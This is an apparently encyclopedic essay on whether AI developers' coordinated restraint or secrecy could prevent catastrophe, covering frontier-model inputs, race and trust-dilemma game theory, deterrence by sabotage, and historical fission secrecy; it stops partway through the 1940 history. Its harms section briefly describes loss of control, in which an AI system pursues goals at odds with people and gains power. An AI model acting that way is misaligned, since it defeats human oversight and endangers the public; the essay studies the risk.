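# Could coordinated restraint or secrecy among AI developers prevent catastrophic harm?

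## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Coordinated restraint means that the organisations able to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems agree to delay or forgo some of that work. Secrecy means that they withhold what an outsider would need to build the same systems. Both ideas belong to a debate about general-purpose AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI) and which can do a wide range of intellectual work, up to and beyond the human level. In September 2026 the heads of several rival American companies said publicly that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump all stood in the way, and that the companies' own proposals depended on collaboration and, to an extent, on government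 regulation.

Some people hope for more than a slowdown. They hope that a government, or another institution with authority over developers, could prevent an AI catastrophe by getting developers to hold back or by keeping the decisive knowledge secret. The hope is most plausible when it starts from scarcity. Few people know how to train a leading model and few organisations can pay for it, so an institution that could reach those few would not have to watch everyone else. Spelled out, the claim needs three premises:

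1. *Staying out.* Enough of the researchers capable of building general-purpose AI leave the field, or never enter it, to stall the work.
2. *Secrecy.* The decisive knowledge stays with the people who already have it.
3. *Holding back.* The developers who remain can credibly promise not to build, or to build later, what they are able to build.

There seems to be no standard statement of the whole argument. The three premises are reconstructed from writers who each accept one and often reject the others.

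The boldest case for staying out of AI research is *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, an essay that an evolutionary psychologist posted in 2023. The author expects lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to provoke public anger, and expects that anger to settle on AI researchers. In the author's view, these researchers are used to prestige and have little practice at being despised, unlike people in, say, behaviour genetics. They also have well-paid alternatives in computer security or gaming, so most of them may leave once friends, landlords and families treat the job as shameful. The author was very uncertain about this prediction, but thought stigma could slow AI more than even draconian regulation. A reader's email in Marginal Revolution's *A brief observation on AGI risk and employee selection (from my email)* (2023) argues that stigma discourages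 thoughtful and public-spirited people first. If that is right, persuading researchers to stay out would make it harder to get the rest to hold back.

Secrecy has fewer open defenders, at least as a means of preventing catastrophe. The nearest position belongs to those who want to stop rivals learning by imitation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible, in a passage that Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes and criticises. That is secrecy for the sake of advantage, which is a different aim from keeping a technology out of everyone's hands. (The "radio silence" that some people read as a sign of secrecy or restraint is a different matter again.)

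Holding back has the most prominent supporters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, a policy now widely known as pacing. He does not argue for stopping, because he writes that not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* goes further and argues that not building AGI "right now, or maybe ever" should be treated as a serious option, because humanity has declined to deploy dangerous technologies before.

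None of the premises has to hold perfectly, because each can make up for failures in the others. If a few researchers refuse to leave the field, secrecy may still keep them from getting what they need, and if a secret leaks, the recipient may choose not to use it. But the claim fails if even one project has the people, the knowledge and the will to go ahead.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company or state project able to train AI models at or near the best existing level. Training adjusts a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. In pre-training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other material through the model and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve its predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower tasks, often by rewarding success,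 a method called reinforcement learning. The finished weights are the product of this process, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to develop it.

This process has four inputs: computing power (usually called "compute"), data, algorithmic insight and staff. They differ a good deal in how far anyone can hide or withhold them.

Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres. The chips are physical goods that few companies make, so a government can withhold them, and a data centre is harder to hide than a file. Estimates of the American compute advantage over China vary with what they include. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay of November 2026, puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. China generates about twice as much electricity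 as the United States, but Qian argues that power cannot make up for missing chips and memory.

Developers can keep only some of their training data secret. Qian notes that Chinese and American companies draw largely on the same internet for pre-training, so there is little to conceal. Post-training needs specialised material that a developer can keep to itself, and this matters more than it used to. By one estimate that Qian cites, OpenAI and Anthropic together devoted only about 5% of their compute to post-training in early 2024, but were expected to devote 55% to it by late 2026. But suppliers sell much of this material, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a company willing to wait a few months can often buy the same datasets far more cheaply.

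Algorithmic insight is knowledge of how to train or run models better, and a person can carry it in their head. A company can decline to publish it but can't take it back from an employee who leaves, or from someone who heard it at a San Francisco house party, one of the routes ChinaTalk mentions. Qian reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Researchers seem to stay mostly because of good pay and plenty of chips.

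Finished weights are the easiest thing for a developer to secure, but also the most damaging to lose, because a thief needs to succeed only once. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), lists better protection of the weights among Anthropic's reasons for postponing its next training run. Some developers instead release open-weight models, which anyone may download. Even when the weights stay secure, a rival can imitate a model by training on its answers, which is called distillation. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that the leading American companies' compute, about 16 times that of their Chinese counterparts, should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. The estimate is rough, and ChinaTalk itself says the evidence is scarce, but even a much smaller effect would mean that selling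 access to a model gives away part of what its developer is trying to keep secret.

### Who the developers are, and how close together

The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also develop AI. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

The leading AI developers are close to one another in capability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had tied at 166 points, just behind two models that shared first place, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. A month later, two newer models led the index, again from Anthropic and OpenAI (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Amodei estimates that American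 frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*).

Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch puts the average gap at about seven months. ChinaTalk would add two months, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. The Hoover essay puts the gap at six to nine months.

A developer that holds back alone delays a capability only until the next developer catches up, and that developer then reaches it first.

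### The harms at issue

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the chance of an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Three of the risks it lists matter most here. The first is misuse, in which a person or group uses a powerful system for malevolent ends, such as making a biological weapon or seizing power. The second is loss of human control, in which the system pursues goals at odds with what people want and gains power in doing so. The third is conflict between states, especially a preventive war to stop an adversary from getting a decisive technology first. The paper also describes slower routes to disaster, in which society gradually hands its decisions to machines or breaks down under repeated disruptions.

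Secrecy mainly helps against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. A terrorist who can obtain neither a model's weights nor the method for building it has no model to misuse. But a developer can still lose control of a model it keeps secret, because securing the weights does not make the model follow instructions. Secrecy reduces this risk only by limiting how many projects take it. Between states, secrecy may do harm, because governments would have to guess what their rivals are building.

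Restraint could reduce all three risks. Nobody can misuse or lose control of a model that was never built, and a state has less reason to attack a rival that has visibly stopped short of a decisive weapon. Restraint can also be milder than not building a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on what safeguards developers install against misuse, how carefully they train a model, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei worries that if only careful developers show restraint, they leave development to careless or hostile ones. That is a strong concern for misuse and conflict. For loss of control, it has to be weighed against the risk that a careful developer in a hurry also loses control of what it builds.

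### Two meanings of "credibly"

The claim that developers could *credibly* hold back has two possible meanings, and either can be true without the other. It may mean that others would have good reason to believe the developers' promise, or that the promise would work if they kept it.

On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic said it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that OpenAI had delayed training of its own most powerful models in September. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary from Tech Trenches, objects that no outsider saw Anthropic's original date or will see the day training begins. But it concedes that the company had already disclosed a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk,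 and concludes that something probably did move. Securities law therefore gave outsiders some reason to believe the announcement, even though none of them had inspected anything.

Suppose Anthropic delays for the full six weeks it promised. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran that delay through a forecasting model at the AI Futures Project, a group that favours a much longer slowdown. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later. The effect is presumably this small because other research continues while the big training run waits. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and such forecasts are uncertain, but the estimate would have to be at least ten times too low for the effect to reach a month. Six weeks is a lot compared with the gap between competitors, which is the comparison Amodei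 was making when he called it "very substantial".

Many of the proposed remedies address only whether a promise of restraint is believed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems and staff. These evaluators could confirm that a pause took place, but they could not lengthen a pause that was too short. Between states, belief matters in its own right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war particularly plausible when a state will not, or cannot, credibly commit in advance to not using AGI to dominate its adversaries.

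### Delay, denial and prevention

Restraint or secrecy could delay a capability, deny it to some actors but not others, or permanently prevent anyone from building it. Evidence from game theory, the history of science, security records and the study of verification needs to be assessed separately for each outcome, because support for one is easily mistaken for support for another. A year-long moratorium, for instance, is evidence that delay is possible but provides very little evidence about permanent prevention.

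Most current proposals aim at delay. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating *when* AIs above a given capability level appear within a jurisdiction. One way to do this is a waiting period, during which a developer may not use a new model to improve the next one. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That estimate rests on the generous assumption that the requirement begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

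Delay averts a catastrophe only if it lasts long enough for people to remove the cause, and they use the time to do so. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. ChinaTalk's analysis weakens part of that argument. If Chinese developers depend on American models to imitate, a slower America also slows China, and the lead shrinks less than one would expect. That makes a modest national slowdown more feasible, but it does not extend a lead of months to many years.

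Secrecy naturally aims at denial, as do export controls. Amodei and OpenAI both support three American bills that would track exported chips more closely, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Denial tends to be temporary. Mantell and Stewart report that on cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If that pattern holds, a company that refuses to sell a dangerous hacking ability to the public delays public access to something similar by roughly half a year. That may be long enough to repair the most exposed software, but it is much less useful against a threat with no quick repair.

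Permanent prevention requires the strongest form of the three premises. They would have to hold indefinitely, for newcomers as well as present developers, while computing power presumably keeps getting cheaper. Few of the people with influence over AI development want permanent prevention. Amodei calls even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which would rule out some systems, but Lotz describes the limits as evolving. Lifland would block existentially dangerous AI only until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Even that very long delay would require developers who are now a few months apart to hold back for years.

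## What game theory says about restraint between rivals

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It is most relevant to the third premise, that developers can credibly promise to hold back, because a developer that holds back has to guess what its rivals will do.

In a simple model, two developers each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race. The payoffs below stand for everything a developer cares about, including profit and safety, and higher numbers are better.

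| A developer's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Both developers would rather hold back together than race together, and each does worst if it holds back while the other races. The outcome depends on whether the payoff from racing against a restrained rival is 5, which is more than the payoff from mutual restraint, or 3, which is less.

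Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields 4p on average. If racing against a restrained rival yields 5, racing yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, on average. Holding back would be better only if 4p were larger than 2 + 3p, which requires p to be above 2, and no probability is above 1. Racing is therefore always better, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers race and each gets 2 when both could have had 4.

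Suppose a developer's payoff is 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If its rival holds back with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Holding back is at least as good when p is 2/3 or higher, so a developer willing to hold back will still race if it thinks its rival is only 60% likely to do the same. This is a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone.

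A promise to hold back can help sustain restraint in the trust dilemma, where a developer that expects its rival to keep the promise wants to keep it too, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each developer does better by breaking it.

It is hard to tell from developers' statements which game they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. But developers in either game prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so these answers fit both. It would be more informative to ask what each developer would do if its rivals had already paused and nobody could see whether it had paused too.

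### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma, at least between states. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. The paper accepts both assumptions and argues that they make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished. An advantage that large would probably require very fast improvement, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. Even a system that obeys its owners would give a few people enormous power over their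 own country, which could end the democracy they had set out to defend. If winning brings all three dangers, a state does worse by racing against a restrained rival than by joining it in restraint.

They also argue that verification can be far from perfect, because a state needs less confidence that its rival will hold back when mutual restraint is worth more relative to a mutual race. Their illustrative payoffs, on the reading that fits their argument, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

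In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it does not build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it regards as equally bad. So it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. The threshold is only 11% in the earlier example, largely because the two examples make different assumptions about a state that holds back alone. In the earlier example, that state does only slightly worse than in a mutual race, whereas here it suffers something as bad as human extinction. A government that equates losing the race with destruction will therefore want confidence closer to 90%.

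The strongest reply to Katzke and Futerman is that a developer that thinks the danger is small is in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a developer, while racing against a restrained rival is worth 6 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at one in two expects 3 from racing, so it prefers mutual restraint and is in a trust dilemma. One that puts the chance at one in six expects 5, so it prefers to race and is in a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is one in three. Two developers with identical values can therefore be in different games because they disagree about the risk. If the more worried developer knows the other is in a prisoner's dilemma, it expects the other to race and so races too.

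I think this reply defeats the general claim that the race is a trust dilemma, but not the narrower claim that states could restrain each other if both came to believe the danger was high. How likely that is depends on people who currently disagree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were lagging behind a rival, and that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

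### Repeated choices

Developers make these choices repeatedly, which can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Under a strategy called grim trigger, each developer holds back as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the round when it cheats (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). If the chance of another round is always at least 1/3, neither developer can expect to gain by cheating.

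The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the other side notices quickly enough. If the chance of another round is 70%, a side gains by cheating when the cheating stays hidden for four rounds, but not when it stays hidden for three. The threat also depends on there being another round. It is weakest when the stakes are highest, because if the winner of a race gains a decisive and lasting advantage, nobody can punish it afterwards.

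*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the level that safety research has reached. Once the leading firm goes above that level, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as the leader moves further above it. "Pacing" here means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

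The result depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how much it pays. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single disaster rate and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
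- Between that and (1 − g)a, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 1/2, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The middle range is the trust dilemma again. In the lowest range the firms face no dilemma, because each earns more if both race than if both pace. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so a danger could be too small to restrain them and still be far too large for the public. Firms that cared about other people's losses would pace more readily.

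Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms can grow more while pacing and so gain less by racing. If a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a while, however, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing may survive only if this delay is short. The months of internal use before an American release are one example of the delay.

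*Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they detect it too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Somewhat faster detection does not always help, because when firms are only moderately confident that their rivals are rational, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

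### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

An older and better-known model supports the opposite conclusion about transparency. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and m, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

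Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/m. Winning is worth se more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the expected gain is xse/m. But the team wins with probability 1/n, and the cut adds x to the risk of disaster if it does, so the expected loss is x/n. The two are equal when s = m/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − m/(en), or zero if m is at least en.

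Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With m = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
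| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Having more teams usually increases the danger, because each team has less chance of winning and so less to lose by cutting corners. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

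Knowledge is also dangerous, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes only as much care as it can without losing the race. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't adjust their precautions this way. At lower enmity, though, knowing every team's capability can be slightly safer than knowing only one's own (see the last two rows).

The model gives some support to secrecy about *progress*, because teams that don't know how close the race is may take more care. It has little bearing on secrecy about *methods*, except that keeping teams out of the race usually makes it safer. Even the support for hiding progress is limited, because in the model's safest case teams don't know their own capability either. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to that situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers still don't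 know exactly what remains to be done, but they can compare test scores and see that they are nearly level.

The result from Armstrong and colleagues depends mostly on three assumptions. The first is that cutting safety work makes a team faster, although in practice some safety work also makes a model more useful. The second is that the first team to finish wins so much that coming second hardly counts. The third is that each team makes a single choice, with no chance to watch its rivals and respond. This last assumption explains most of the conflict with Fudenberg and Koh. Knowing that a rival is close gives a developer a reason to hurry when there is no agreement to enforce, but lets it catch cheating when there is one. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international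 technology races*, likewise find that revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending partly on whether states discover that they are far apart in capability.

There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to the opponent's actions. But these findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers did not register in advance. The race was also short, and players risked only their own payoffs, not a disaster that would hit everyone.

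### Sharing technology to keep a rival out

If more competitors make a race more dangerous, a leader might try to persuade the others not to compete. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a leader that does this by giving technology away. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

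In the model, two states can pay for research in each period. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery, and any discovery might produce transformative AI, which brings its first owner a large and lasting benefit. Research also sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

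Each side has a reason to accept the deal. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. When the prize for winning is large, the deal may work only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, the deal works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader is no longer worried enough to share.

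Paying the laggard may not keep it out of the race. A laggard that has received a lump sum can race anyway. If the leader makes regular payments instead, the gap grows while the laggard does no research, until the leader has no reason to go on paying. A laggard that expects this may start racing early, so the deal can collapse before it begins. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word.

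The deal can also work without verification, for some values of the model's parameters. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may still prefer to keep to the deal and take the free technology. Otherwise it would have to pay for the research and bear the risk of accidents, and this would add only a small chance of winning if transformative AI is far off. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can promise one piece of knowledge every few periods, and the laggard only has to check that it arrives. Stafford and Trager test these two cases separately, so they do not show that the deal works when neither side can see what the other is doing.

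Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states, but there are only nine. Security guarantees also helped keep the number low, however, and some studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. In AI, the leader may also have less to offer than the game-theoretic model assumes, because laggards can learn by downloading open-weight models and imitating closed ones, as well as from their own research and what the leader shares. Even when the deal works, one project remains and the leader goes on to build transformative AI, so the deal gives no protection if that project goes wrong.

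### Making restraint believable

A state that is ahead in AI may frighten its rivals even if it has no plans to attack them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could reassure them. In the paper, "restraint" means that the country would not use very powerful AI to threaten another state's survival, though it might still build it. This kind of restraint could also make rivals more willing to hold back on development, because a rival that does not expect to be destroyed has less to fear from falling behind. In the trust dilemma above, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1 lowers the confidence a developer needs from 2/3 to 1/2.

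Patell and Guest describe two ways to make such a promise credible. One is costly signals, which include public commitments that would damage the United States' reputation if it broke them. The other is what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy its rivals even if it later wanted to. They consider measures such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that specify how a model should behave, and using hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities.

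The main objection, which Patell and Guest discuss themselves, is that a promise made now has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A penalty of 2 for breaking a promise would cut the payoff for domination from 5 to 3, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. But if powerful AI raised that payoff to 50, the same penalty would hardly matter. An aggressive government could accept sacrifices today and break its word once it was strong enough. Governments also change, so a sincere promise from one president may not reassure a rival about the next. Patell and Guest accept that reassurance would be very hard if the United States were certain to gain overwhelming power. They are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether it will, because the United States would then only have to reassure them enough to make a preventive war look like a bad idea.

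Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a harsher approach in 2025, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical attacks on its data centres. This threat can deter racing even if sabotage isn't certain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose sabotage reduces the payoff for racing against a restrained rival from 5 to 0. If the chance of sabotage is above one in five, the average payoff for racing alone falls below the 4 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

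The main objection to MAIM is that carrying out the threat could start a war between nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might think it could contain a limited strike but could not be sure how the other side would respond. If states are afraid to strike, the threat may not deter anyone. States that are willing to strike could cause a catastrophe by acting on a false alarm. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree sharply about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. MAIM also requires states to detect a dangerous project, even a hidden one, while they can still stop it.

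### What the models can and cannot show

Models like these show that restraint is easier to sustain when both sides think the danger is high, when each can quickly see what the other is doing, and when the race has no final round that lets the winner escape punishment. A proposal gives rivals no new reason to hold back unless it improves at least one of these conditions or the payoffs.

These models cannot show whether the conditions hold. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how the risk of disaster grows, but nobody has measured that risk for real AI systems, and developers disagree about it. Small errors in estimating it could change which choice is better. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The difference is about 1.5%, far smaller than any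 plausible uncertainty about the risk. Most of these models also have just two players, each with a single set of goals, whereas a real developer has investors, staff and a government that may want different things. Even a pause, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026, does not reveal which game a developer thinks it is in, because the developer might have paused whatever its rivals did.

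## Past attempts by scientists to keep silent or to stop

Scientists have several times tried to keep dangerous knowledge secret or to stop dangerous work, and people arguing about AI often cite the same few attempts. Two of them, over nuclear fission and cryptography, were mainly attempts at secrecy. Three others, over recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror bacteria, were mainly attempts at restraint. In the sixth, the Soviet Union promised to give up biological weapons and used secrecy to break the promise. The same questions help with all six: who and how many had to agree, what they gave up, who didn't comply, how long the arrangement lasted and what it achieved.

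### Nuclear fission: one refusal in 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons before anybody knew how to make one. In 1933 he realised that if a particle such as a neutron could make a nucleus give off two more, the process might repeat and release enormous energy. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found the secrecy alien and thought the chain reaction unworkable, and the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind would indeed not have worked.

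At the end of 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons split uranium. The next question was whether a splitting nucleus also released neutrons, and if so how many. Only two groups were doing the necessary experiment, though physicists assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. One group was under Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) in Paris, and the other was around Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York. An agreement between the two might therefore have kept the answer out of print, at least for a while.

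Szilard first approached Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled urging in this letter that nobody publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a vaguer letter, in which Szilard said that a cable might follow in a few weeks and that perhaps physicists should do something to prevent publication. No cable came. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. In March, Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

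The Columbia group had by then found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, and the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results privately in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and a team in Washington promised to cooperate, but the French had not yet agreed.

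Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". He believed in open science, and he could hardly imagine everyone keeping to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. Copies passing among four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An inaccurate American news release had also led the team to think the main result was already out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that was sent before all the Americans joined the agreement.

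Joliot may have faced what game theorists call a trust dilemma, since he thought the plan was reasonable but did not expect others to keep to it. Szilard wanted Columbia to keep withholding its papers even if others published, because it could read Joliot's results without revealing its own. George Pegram, Columbia's senior physicist, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia published the papers.

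On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this paper with prompting physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. Even a complete agreement among the western laboratories would only have caused a delay, because German chemists had discovered fission and, according to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov and a colleague soon did their own experiment on the number of neutrons.

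### The American silence of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to print papers on it. The American government had a uranium committee but left it to the physicists to decide what to keep secret, and as late as April 1940 an admiral suggested that they censor themselves.

In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper concluding that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing it. (The paper also served as leverage, because Einstein told officials it would be published if the government took no interest.) Szilard then persuaded Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could undergo fission. The element was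 plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb.

In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed the next leak, a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported the first step in the process that Turner had described. They had not connected their work with fission and did not know they had anything to hide. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send him possibly sensitive papers. A small subcommittee would advise on whether to print them. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would still get credit. Szilard had earlier suggested compensating young physicists for withholding their work.

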